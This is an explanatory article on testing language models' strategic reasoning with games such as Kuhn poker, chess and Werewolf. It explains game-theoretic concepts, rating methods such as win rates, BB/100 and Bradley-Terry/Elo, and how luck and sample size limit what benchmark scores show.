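# Testing the strategic reasoning of language models with games, and why win rates and payoffs alone are fragile

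## What is strategic reasoning, and how can a game test it in a language model?

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action when its result also depends on what others choose, as chess players and unions negotiating wages do. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now need it too, because companies and researchers have begun to let them run small shops and trade in experimental markets. Researchers usually test how well the models reason strategically by having them play games such as poker, chess or the party game Werewolf. A program records what each model won, and the average over many games becomes its score. This score is easy to compute, but it is much less clear what we can infer from it about the model's reasoning.

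Definitions of strategic reasoning differ a little in emphasis. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *LLM as a Mastermind*, define it as the ability to anticipate and influence the actions of others, in either competitive or cooperative settings. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) bases its definition on predicting others' actions and adapting to them. In poker, a player bluffs to influence what an opponent does, and adapts after noticing over twenty hands that the opponent never bluffs. A test can require one of these abilities without requiring the other.

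Both definitions exclude planning in situations where no other agent is planning too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates the difference with a river and three bridges. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. A traveller who wants to get across alive need only compare the risks, because the rocks and cobras don't respond to his plans. The problem changes if an armed pursuer is on the far bank and can wait at any one bridge. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning as well as he can. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a task without other agents, however hard, does not test strategic reasoning.

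### The parts of a game

Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry calls them interactive and gives chess, elections and arms races as examples. A game has players, the actions open to each player at each point, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each final outcome is for each player. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation where the player might have to act. A mixed strategy leaves some of those choices to chance, with fixed probabilities.

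*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library of games and algorithms, sets out the formal definition of a game that much of this research uses. A history is the sequence of actions from the start of the game, including the moves of "chance", an extra player who shuffles and deals with fixed probabilities. A state groups all the histories that the player about to act cannot tell apart. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every state contains exactly one history, so the player knows everything that has happened. Poker is a game of imperfect information because some states contain several histories, one for each hand the opponent might hold.

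Games also differ in how much the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such constraint, so the players may both do well or both do badly.

The river gives a small example. Leave out the cobras, and let the fugitive's payoff be his chance of crossing alive:

| | Hunter waits at the safe bridge | Hunter waits at the rocky bridge |
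|---|---|---|
| **Fugitive takes the safe bridge** | 0 | 1 |
| **Fugitive takes the rocky bridge** | 0.9 | 0 |

The hunter's payoff is 1 minus the number shown, so the two payoffs add up to 1. Subtracting a constant from one player's payoff doesn't change either player's best choice, so the game works exactly like a zero-sum one.

A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Suppose the hunter waits at the safe bridge three times out of four and at the rocky bridge otherwise. The fugitive then has a 0.25 chance of surviving the safe bridge and a 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 chance of surviving the rocky bridge, so the rocky bridge is his best response. Regret is the difference between an action's payoff and that of the best action available at that decision. Taking the safe bridge against this hunter has a regret of 0.675 − 0.25 = 0.425.

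A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) built on the theory of two-person zero-sum games developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. At the river, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the hunter wants to wait at whichever bridge the fugitive chooses, and he then wants to switch to the other. The equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random with set probabilities. The fugitive takes the safe bridge with probability 9/19 and the rocky one with probability 10/19, while the hunter waits at the safe bridge with probability 10/19 and at the rocky one with probability 9/19. The fugitive then survives with probability 9/19, about 0.474, wherever the hunter waits. This is the value of the game, and neither player can improve on it alone. The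 fugitive uses the rocky bridge slightly more often than the safe one, though he would always take the safe one if there were no hunter.

Exploitability states how far below the value of the game a best-responding opponent can hold a strategy. A fugitive who tosses a fair coin survives with probability 0.45 if the hunter always waits at the safe bridge, so his exploitability is about 0.024. One who always takes the safe bridge has an exploitability of 0.474, the whole value of the game. An equilibrium strategy has none. (For a pair of strategies, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) has the usual formula: the average of what the two players would each gain by switching to a best response.)

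Equilibrium is a less reliable guide when players' interests only partly conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Each then serves five years in prison, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent. Other general-sum games have several equilibria. The Stanford entry describes a game where both players get 10 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other, and the definition of equilibrium alone gives no reason to prefer the first.

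### Kuhn poker

Real poker is too large to work through by hand. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut it down to a game that he could solve completely, and it has served as a laboratory specimen ever since. The pack has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each of two players puts in an ante of one chip and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The players then take turns to pass or to bet one chip, and there is room for only one bet and one reply to it. Betting in reply to a bet is what poker players know as calling, and passing in reply is folding. The betting can take five courses:

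| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | – | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | – | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet | – | higher card wins 2 |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty possible plays. Some decisions are trivial: nobody should call with the 1, which cannot win, or fold the 3, which cannot lose. Others depend on how the opponent plays. Suppose the first player holds the 2, passes, and faces a bet. The opponent is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3, and always bets the 3. The first player can safely fold every time if the opponent never bets the 1. But if the opponent always bets it, calling wins as often as it loses, which is clearly better than folding and losing a chip.

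If the opponent bluffs with the 1 one time in three, a bet is then a bluff one time in four. Calling earns the first player 2 × ¼ − 2 × ¾ = −1 on average, the same as folding, so she can't gain by choosing one over the other. Kuhn proved that the second player has only one optimal plan, which is to bluff with the 1 a third of the time after a pass and call with the 2 a third of the time after a bet. The first player has many optimal plans. She may bet the 3 at once with any probability, provided that she bets the 1 a third as often. With the 2 she always passes first, then calls a bet with a probability equal to her probability of betting the 1 plus ⅓.

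When both play optimally, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn suggested that she is at a disadvantage because she has to take the initiative.

### One turn of play

A language model takes in text and produces text, so to play a game it needs a program around it, which researchers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as the code that constructs the model's prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the state. In a game test, the harness also enforces the rules and records the result.

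Suppose a model playing Kuhn poker moves first, holds the 2, has passed, and now faces a bet. The harness gives it a written description of the rules, its own card, the betting so far and often the legal actions, but not the opponent's card. The model replies, perhaps after long written reasoning, with a single action in a prescribed format. A parser in the harness looks for that action in the reply, and the harness then checks whether it is legal. "Bet" is legal here, but "raise to three" is not, because Kuhn poker has no raises. If the move is legal, the harness updates the state. A bet here ends the hand, so the harness compares the cards and records a win or a loss of two chips. In a longer game, it would describe the new state to the next player and repeat the process.

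Designers have to decide things that the rules of the game leave open, such as whether to list the legal moves and what happens when a model fails to give one. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf. Its chess harness gives the model the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model that fails four times in a row to produce a legal move loses the game. In its poker harness, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on newly generated card games, does list the legal actions, and its harness plays a random one when the parser can't interpret a reply. This happened on at most 0.33% of any model's moves in the tournament.

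Another such choice is how much a model can remember from earlier hands, since it carries over only what the harness puts into the prompt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues group their poker hands into episodes of a hundred, show the model the full record of earlier hands in the episode, and reveal both players' cards after every hand, so that the models can learn each other's habits. Shadarevian and colleagues also have models bet, but on single deals without any memory. Their models can still reason about what a likely opponent would do, but they have almost no evidence about the actual one and so little room to adapt.

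### Why researchers turned to games

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. As models improve, the best ones all score near the top and the test no longer separates them (saturation). The questions and answers also spread across the internet and get into training data (contamination), so a high score may reflect memory. Having people or other models judge free-form answers avoids the fixed list, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that such judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

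A game has no answer key to leak, and its rules decide the result, so there is no judge to flatter. The opponent also supplies the difficulty, so games between models get harder as the models improve, at least while the game has depth left. Tic-tac-toe has too little depth for this, since two competent players will always draw. Games can also test whether a model uses beliefs about other players to choose its moves. Many earlier tests asked only what a character in a short story believed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that a model can recognise the right answer to such a question without being able to use beliefs about others in its own interactions.

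The case for testing with games is good, but its weakest part is contamination, because a model may have learned a game's strategy from its training data. People have written about chess and poker for centuries, and Kuhn's solution has been in print since 1950. A model that has memorised the rule "bluff one time in three" will play that part of Kuhn poker perfectly. Costarelli and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing obscure board and card games, with no published strategy guides that they knew of and no forums devoted to better play. They conceded that GPT-4, one of the models they tested, had already learned the rules, and that they could not tell whether its training data also included strategy advice. Shadarevian and colleagues generate new games on demand, which is a stronger remedy. This rules out a memorised solution but still lets the model apply general strategic knowledge,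 which is what they want to measure.

### Utility and competence

A model's utility score is what it earned in play, averaged over games, and may be a win rate, points or chips. The score is supposed to indicate competence, which is the ability to choose well with the information available at the time, against a range of opponents and in situations the test did not include. The harness can record utility directly, but evaluators have to infer competence.

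The river game shows how much utility and the quality of strategic reasoning can differ. Suppose the hunter always waits at the rocky bridge. A fugitive who always takes the safe bridge survives every time, while one who plays the equilibrium survives 47% of the time. The first fugitive does far better by utility, although any hunter who thought about his choice would catch him. We also can't tell from his perfect record whether he worked out the hunter's habit and exploited it, which is strategic reasoning of a high order, or took the safe bridge without thinking of the hunter at all.

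A strong player can also score poorly. In Kuhn poker, a perfect player who always moves first loses chips on average to another perfect player, because moving first is a disadvantage. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, the best anyone can do is break even on average over both seats, so a score near zero is evidence of excellent play. Five of the leading models that Shadarevian and colleagues tested came close, averaging −0.004 chips per deal on games small enough to solve, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

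Sometimes a recorded payoff is unrelated to the model's choices. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reviewed the transcripts of their earlier study, they found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return nothing. The parsers silently substituted fixed moves, which were then scored as the models' own.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as strategic competence. Pechon-Elkins and Chun define it by behaviour, so a player qualifies if its actions are consistent with modelling the other players, updating that model and using it to decide, whatever its internal process. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) want a stricter standard, arguing in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* that most evaluations compare play with a Nash equilibrium and overlook the depth of reasoning behind it. The behavioural standard is easier to test and probably enough for most practical purposes, but even that standard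 requires more evidence than a chip total, because it concerns how a player responds to what others do.

How much this matters depends on how the score will be used. A company that will run a model against the same opponents as in the test, with the same rules and software, can take the utility score more or less as it stands if the test included enough games. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will do against other opponents or in another game needs separate evidence that the score reflects the model's competence, because the prediction relies on that competence.

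## How do existing benchmarks turn play into a score?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. A game benchmark produces a long record of matches, which its designers have to reduce to one number per model. They can do this in several ways, and two reasonable methods can rank the same models differently on the same matches.

### Averages

The simplest score is the win rate, which usually counts a draw as half a win:

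win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games played

Where the size of a win matters too, designers average the payoff instead:

average payoff = total payoff ÷ games played

Poker players state this average in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, so dividing by it puts games with different stakes on one scale:

BB/100 = 100 × net big blinds won ÷ hands played

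In two-player poker, the players take turns posting the big blind and the small blind, which is usually half as large. A player who always folds therefore loses at most 0.75 big blinds a hand on average, or 75 big blinds per 100 hands (75 BB/100). GPT-5 mini did worse, losing 95 BB/100 in a tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran between ten models. The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 47 BB/100, or roughly 84,000 big blinds over its 180,000 hands.

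*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early suite of ten games that includes tic-tac-toe, uses a related score. Its "normalized relative advantage" compares what two models scored against each other and, in zero-sum games, runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the model did better than its opponent, and zero means they were even. The fixed range lets readers compare results from games with different payoffs. But each score applies to only one pairing, and an advantage of 0.3 over a weak model is a smaller achievement than the same advantage over a strong one. For its zero-sum games, *GTBench* also reports Elo ratings, which account for the opponent's strength.

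### Ratings from head-to-head results

Most such ratings rest on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every player a positive number for strength and assumes that, if A has strength a and B has strength b,

P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b)

A program then searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. Suppose A won 30 of 40 games against B. The best fit makes A three times as strong as B, since 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%. If B is three times as strong as C, then A is nine times as strong as C and should win 90% of their games, even if the two have never met. This is useful when a benchmark has too many pairings to play them all, but it assumes that each player is equally strong against every opponent, which is not always true.

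Elo ratings, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is A's rating minus B's

A player three times as strong as another is therefore rated 191 points higher. On Game Arena's chess leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 is rated 1009 and GPT-5.2 is rated 933. With this 76-point gap, o3 should take about 61% of the points when the two play each other, counting a draw as half a point (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−76/400)) ≈ 0.61). With a 400-point gap, the higher-rated player should take about 91%.

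Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero and measured the rest from there, so o3's Game Arena rating of 1009 doesn't predict how it would do against a club player rated 1009. To link these ratings roughly to those used elsewhere in chess, they also had the models play the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels with approximately known ratings. They caution that this calibration is less reliable for models outside the engine's range.

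In human chess, a player's Elo rating changes after each game by K × (S − P), where S is the result (1, ½ or 0), P is the result expected from the players' ratings, and K is a fixed step size. Updating after each game suits people because their skill changes over time. The skill of a language model with fixed weights does not, so Costarelli and colleagues preferred to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all their matches at once. Game Arena does this too, but still calls the resulting ratings Elo.

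Costarelli and colleagues pitted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against each other, a human, and a player that chose moves at random. Some versions of the models had prompts or search methods meant to improve their reasoning. The human rated far higher than the rest, at 1.76 on a natural-log scale. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning reached 0.16, the random player −0.50, and plain GPT-4 −0.89. Taken literally, these ratings imply that the random player would beat plain GPT-4 about 60% of the time.

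They attributed this odd result mostly to a single game in which GPT-4 lost every match, and thought the penalty too harsh. The penalty was so large because the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate for a player that has lost every match, since each lower rating fits the record slightly better than the last. The reported rating then depends on technical choices, such as when the program stops searching. A plain win rate for that game would have been zero, the lowest possible value.

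### Game Arena

The number of benchmarks grew quickly after 2024, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list several from 2025. Game Reasoning Arena used the OpenSpiel library to have models play classical games and recorded their written reasoning. PokerBattle was an online cash tournament in which nine models played about 3,800 hands of no-limit hold'em. MindGames, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used four games that required theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that much of this work was released as fixed datasets or one-off tournaments, often too small to support the conclusions.

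Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle, is meant to be permanent. Its designers began with three games that differ in what the players can see and whether they can talk:

| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players** | 2 | 2 | 8, in two teams |
| **Hidden from a player** | nothing | the opponent's cards | the others' roles |
| **Talk between players** | none | none | public debate |
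| **Amount of play** | 40 games per pair | 20,000 hands per pair | about 31,500 games in all |
| **Main score** | Elo, from a Bradley-Terry fit | BB/100 | game-theoretic rating |

All three use only text. The models have no tools, such as a chess engine, and run on their makers' default settings. The tournaments are round-robins, in which every model plays every other under the same conditions. In chess, each model plays White in half of its games. In poker, both players start every hand with 100 big blinds, so a heavy loss in one hand doesn't leave a model short of chips in the next.

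The prompts also state what the models should aim for. In chess, the model is told to play the strongest move, because it might otherwise take the exchange for a friendly game. In poker, the prompt was written with advice from professionals, and the model is told to maximise its expected winnings by starting from equilibrium play and departing from it when the opponent shows a weakness. Without such a prompt, a model might reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining, and it would score lower on BB/100 because it was pursuing a different aim.

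In the chess games, the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been almost level at the top, swapped places, and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

Werewolf is the hardest of the three to score. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The other six form the village team. The seer learns one player's role each night, the doctor can protect someone, and the other four have no special powers. By day all the survivors argue and vote on whom to expel. The village team wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the village team in number.

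In Werewolf, a model's win rate depends heavily on the roles it is assigned. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of the games. The seer could reveal its role at once and have the doctor protect it every night, which left the werewolves few ways to win. Four rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%, which is closer to even but still too unbalanced for a plain win rate to be a good score.

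Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues work out each model's win rate in each role, then set up an imaginary contest with three participants. Two of them each choose a model, aiming for the higher win rate in the role under test. The third chooses the role, and earns more the larger the gap between the two models' win rates, whichever is ahead. At equilibrium, the third participant favours roles that separate good players from bad ones. A model's rating is its average performance against the combinations of opponent and role that come up at that equilibrium. The researchers use a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the choices, and pick the one that spreads its weight most widely so that a single noisy role can't dominate.

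This method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5 mini last of eight models. Three simpler methods, Elo ratings and two borrowed from voting theory, gave the same order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still prefer their own rating because it separates the best models more clearly and shows which roles a model plays badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did poorly as the seer.

### Chips or wins

The choice of score matters more in poker. Grok 4 came third in the Game Arena tournament, with 27 BB/100, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its high total came from large gains against weak players, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. OpenAI's o3 earned only slightly more, at 30 BB/100, but lost to just one opponent. The two models are close when scored by chips won, but would be far apart if scored by head-to-head results.

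A player can win most of its deals and still lose chips overall. For example, a player that wins one chip in each of eight deals and loses six chips in each of two others has a win rate of 80% but is down four chips. A poker player can easily get such a record by winning small pots and calling too often in big ones.

Shadarevian and colleagues measured the disagreement on their newly generated card games. Their main ranking uses the chip margin, which is what one model gained in a deal minus what the other gained. Winning three chips gives a margin of six, because the opponent loses three. They assume that

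margin = strength of A − strength of B + luck

and choose the strengths, which add up to zero, to fit the recorded margins as closely as possible. This is the Bradley-Terry idea with chips in place of wins. GPT-6 Astra came out at +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B at −2.56, so the fit predicts a margin of 3.28 chips per deal between them. When the two actually met, the average margin was 3.20.

They then fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the same matches, counting only who won and leaving out ties. The two rankings of the twelve models had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical orderings. With twelve models, this means that a typical model moves by two or three places. Some of those moves probably involve models that were nearly level, since several of the leaders have overlapping margins of error. But the ranking by wins also systematically favours models that win often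 but by small margins.

Which ranking is better depends on what the models were trying to do. Shadarevian and colleagues told them to maximise their expected chips, which sometimes means accepting a likely small loss for the chance of a large gain. Ranking by wins would penalise models for following that instruction, but would be right for a knockout tournament, where the margin of victory doesn't matter.

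When stakes vary from game to game, counting chips gives more weight to games with large pots. To check whether this affected the ranking, Shadarevian and colleagues divided each game's margins by the typical spread of its payoffs under random play. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. On these fifty games, how they scaled the chips mattered very little, although the choice between counting chips and counting wins mattered a good deal.

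### One ranking from ten games

Game Arena's three scores can't be averaged directly because there is no known conversion between units such as chess rating points and poker's big blinds. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later, larger version of the platform combines its games into the Unified Leaderboard, which covers 39 models and ten games. Five are board games with no hidden information, including chess, checkers and Dots and Boxes. The others are poker, Bargaining, a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, and two team games.

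Existing benchmarks first reduce every match to a win, a draw or a loss. A poker match of 100 hands becomes a single result, and so does a negotiation over books, hats and basketballs in Bargaining. This makes the games comparable but discards the margin of victory. That is tolerable in poker, where the result already reflects the size of the pots across all 100 hands, though a model that plays for maximum chips gets no credit for winning by more. It is more serious in Bargaining, because both sides can do well and a good negotiator doesn't have to come out ahead of its partner.

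The number of matches also varies greatly between games. A scheduling program stops arranging matches between two models once the results show with enough confidence which is stronger, and poker takes many matches to reach that point because luck plays such a large part. By November 2026 the models had played 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess games. If every match counted equally, poker would have more than three times the influence of chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore give each match a weight of 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of matches in that game, so the weights within each game add up to one. Costarelli and colleagues used the same weights in 2024 to draw the samples of matches for their ratings.

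Two models and two games are enough to show the effect:

| | Matches | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| **Game 2** | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| **Every match equal** | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |
| **Every game equal** | – | – | 60% |

A is about 42 Elo points behind if every match counts equally, but about 70 points ahead if every game counts equally. A table like this isn't enough to rate 39 models, so the program fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the weighted results and converts the resulting strengths to Elo.

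Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. The gap between the first two means the leader should beat the runner-up about 59% of the time. Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the games. Dropping the weights reversed the order of only 20 of the 741 pairs of models, although one model moved by five places. Giving equal weight to each category of game, so that the five board games no longer made up half of the total, reversed 30 pairs. The most-played games could in principle dominate the combined score, but in these results the weighting had little effect on the overall order.

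A single rating hides much more information than the choice of weights does. Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall, yet it came last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid to complete squares. The unified ratings imply an 86% chance that it beats GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, but the separate ratings for Dots and Boxes imply only 48%. Some models also haven't played every game. Gemini 4 Carbon has no poker results, so its rating comes from nine games.

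Because a single rating summarizes ten different strengths, it also depends on how a model's matches are divided among its opponents. Plomecka and colleagues found this when they simulated removing and re-entering each model, with its strength in every game unchanged. The simulated scheduler stopped one-sided pairings sooner than the real one had, so the model played a larger share of its matches against opponents near its own level, which pulled ratings towards the middle. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, a drop about as large as the 63-point gap between first and second place.

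## How much of a score is luck?

If two equally strong models play 40 games without draws, they have about a one in eight chance of tying 20–20, so one will usually finish ahead. Anyone who ranks models by their results therefore has to estimate how large a lead luck alone can produce.

### Where the chance comes from

Some of the luck comes from the game itself. In poker, one player may get a pair of aces while the other gets a hand not worth playing. Many games without cards favour whoever moves first. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a version of Hex with hidden moves. In Four in a Row, a relative of Connect Four, a first mover who plays perfectly always wins.

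Language models also add randomness to the score. A model picks each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely option, which would suppress mixed strategies such as bluffing one time in three. Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept the temperature at 1 for this reason. A temperature of zero wouldn't remove all the randomness anyway. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEMO* that some models vary their answers even at settings that should make them deterministic.

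Small differences can also grow during a game. Each move becomes part of the text that the players read next, so one unusual bet early on can change the opponent's reply and every move after it. Two chess games that first differ at the third move may have reached very different positions by the thirtieth. This makes a single game hard to predict, but averaging over many separate games still works. Averaging works less well when one result affects the next. In Game Arena's 100-hand poker episodes, a wrong belief about the opponent formed in the tenth hand may lead a player to lose chips in the next ninety.

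### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose a model wins each game with probability p and the games are independent. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of one result, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p × (1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of wins in n games has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). To get the win rate we divide the number of wins by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, or the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one:

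standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of observed win rates lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For 40 games between equal models, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079, so the margin is about ±15 percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, which makes the margin roughly ±108 Elo.

| Games between equal models | 95% margin, percentage points | 95% margin, Elo |
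|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 | ±108 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±68 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±34 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 | ±17 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Draws narrow it a little, because half a point is close to the average score. If two equal players draw half of their games, the variance falls by half and the margin by about 30%.

Luck usually inflates the top score more than the others. If ten equal models each play 40 games against an eleventh of the same strength, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average. Xie and colleagues faced this problem when choosing between candidate prompts, because a prompt that has won three games out of three may have been lucky. They subtracted a measure of uncertainty from each prompt's estimated skill, which favours prompts with a longer winning record.

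In Game Arena's main chess tournament, each model played 40 games against each of ten opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give o3 a rating of 1009, with a 95% interval of 928 to 1107, and GPT-5.2 a rating of 933, with an interval of 849 to 1018. These intervals are much wider than the ±34 in the table for 400 games. Many of the games were one-sided, and a one-sided result is weak evidence of a model's exact strength. The ratings are also measured relative to the weakest model, so an error in placing that model shifts all the others. That shared error cancels out when we compare o3 with GPT-5.2, so the overlap between their intervals overstates the uncertainty about which is stronger. The two leading Gemini 3 models were only 28 points apart, and luck could easily explain why they swapped places in the second tournament.

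### How many games are enough

If two models are 50 Elo points apart, the stronger one should win about 57.2% of their games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated how many games it takes to detect this with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent results between 0 and 1:

P(the observed win rate is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is 0.072, the stronger model's expected lead over an even score. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

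n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.072²) ≈ 356

The inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of results. But 356 games don't guarantee that the test will detect the gap. If the true rate is 57.2%, about half of all tests will give a lower figure, within 7.2 points of an even score, and by this standard those tests can't rule out that the models are equal.

A power calculation starts from the chance of detecting the gap. For an 80% chance, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm between equal models, the normal approximation gives

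n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.495) ÷ 0.0715)² ≈ 380

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and multiplies the standard deviation of a single result when the models are equal. The 0.84 sets the chance of detection and multiplies the standard deviation when they are 50 points apart. The 0.0715 is the lead before rounding. The two answers are so close partly by coincidence, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a more conservative bound on error, while the power calculation also requires a set chance of detecting the gap. With 40 games, the same test would detect a 50-point gap only about one time in seven.

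Pechon-Elkins and Chun had only 10 to 18 games per pairing in each type of game, so they make no claims about single pairings and rely on ratings that pool a model's results against all its opponents. The typical standard error of those ratings is still about 40 Elo points, which gives a margin of ±78, so even the pooled results can't reliably separate models 50 points apart.

### Poker needs far more play

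Poker results swing widely because a few large pots can outweigh hundreds of small ones. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 won 47 BB/100 over 180,000 hands, with a 95% interval of 40 to 54. From this published interval we can calculate what a smaller test would have found. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so at PokerBattle's 3,800 hands per model, the margin would be

7 × √(180,000 ÷ 3,800) ≈ 48 BB/100

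The interval would then run from about −1 to 95, so 3,800 hands would not have been enough to distinguish the clear winner of Game Arena from a player who breaks even. The calculation assumes the same spread per hand in both tests. It probably understates the margin for PokerBattle, because Game Arena reduced its spread with duplicate play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues believe nobody had used duplicate play before in a poker benchmark for language models.

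How much luck affects a score also depends on how the model plays. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro played 180,000 hands each, but Grok 4's margin of error is ±12 BB/100 and Gemini 3 Pro's is ±4. When an opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 reraised 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro reraised 6% of the time and folded 44%. Grok 4 was therefore probably playing for larger pots, which would make its results vary more.

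Even 180,000 hands are barely enough to determine whether a model close to breaking even is winning. Gemini 3 Flash won 5.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with an interval of 0 to 12. Cutting the margin of error from 6 to 2 would take nine times as many hands, or about 1.6 million. Each pairing has only 20,000 hands, so its margin would be roughly three times as wide as the margin on a model's total. An apparent cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may therefore be due to chance.

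### Repeating the whole evaluation

All these calculations assume that chance enters separately in each game or episode. Researchers can check this by repeating the whole evaluation with nothing changed on purpose. Xie and colleagues did so while testing MEMO, a method by which a model improves its prompt through games against itself and stores the lessons for later. (They also varied the wording of prompts, which is a separate source of instability.)

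For comparison, GPT-4o-mini played five games with a default prompt, including Kuhn poker, two negotiation games and the Italian card game Briscola, with 50 matches against each of three other models per run. Over three runs, it won an average of 25.1% of its matches, with a relative standard error of 44.9%. Relative standard error is the standard error divided by the average, so a model with a 30% win rate and this relative error would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

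It's unclear what the 44.9% measures. Xie and colleagues define it as the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, but their results for the improved prompts fit a different calculation, which divides each game's standard deviation by √3 times its mean and then averages over the five games. If they calculated the 44.9% for the default prompt in the same way, Briscola explains part of why it is so high. GPT-4o-mini won only 0.3% of its Briscola matches, so one extra win makes a large relative difference. But with three runs, this measure can't exceed 100% for any game, so the other four games would still have to average at least 31%. Chance in 150 independent matches per run would produce only about 7%.

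Xie and colleagues suggest that early errors compounded, but they did not measure this, and compounding alone can't explain the excess. It may decide who wins a match, but each match starts afresh, so the win rate over 150 matches should still vary about as much as the standard error predicts. Something may have differed between whole runs, such as the version of a model that a provider was serving. Alternatively, the 44.9% may not measure variation between reruns. Xie and colleagues say that MEMO cut run-to-run variance sevenfold compared with a reinforcement-learning method, from 43.3% to 6.4%, but the 43.3% matches the spread of that method's win rates across its three opponents. The three separate results for the default prompt would settle the question, but they did not publish them.

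Even if the 44.9% does describe reruns, three runs can show that a single run is unreliable, but they are too few to measure how large the instability is. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation may be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three results.

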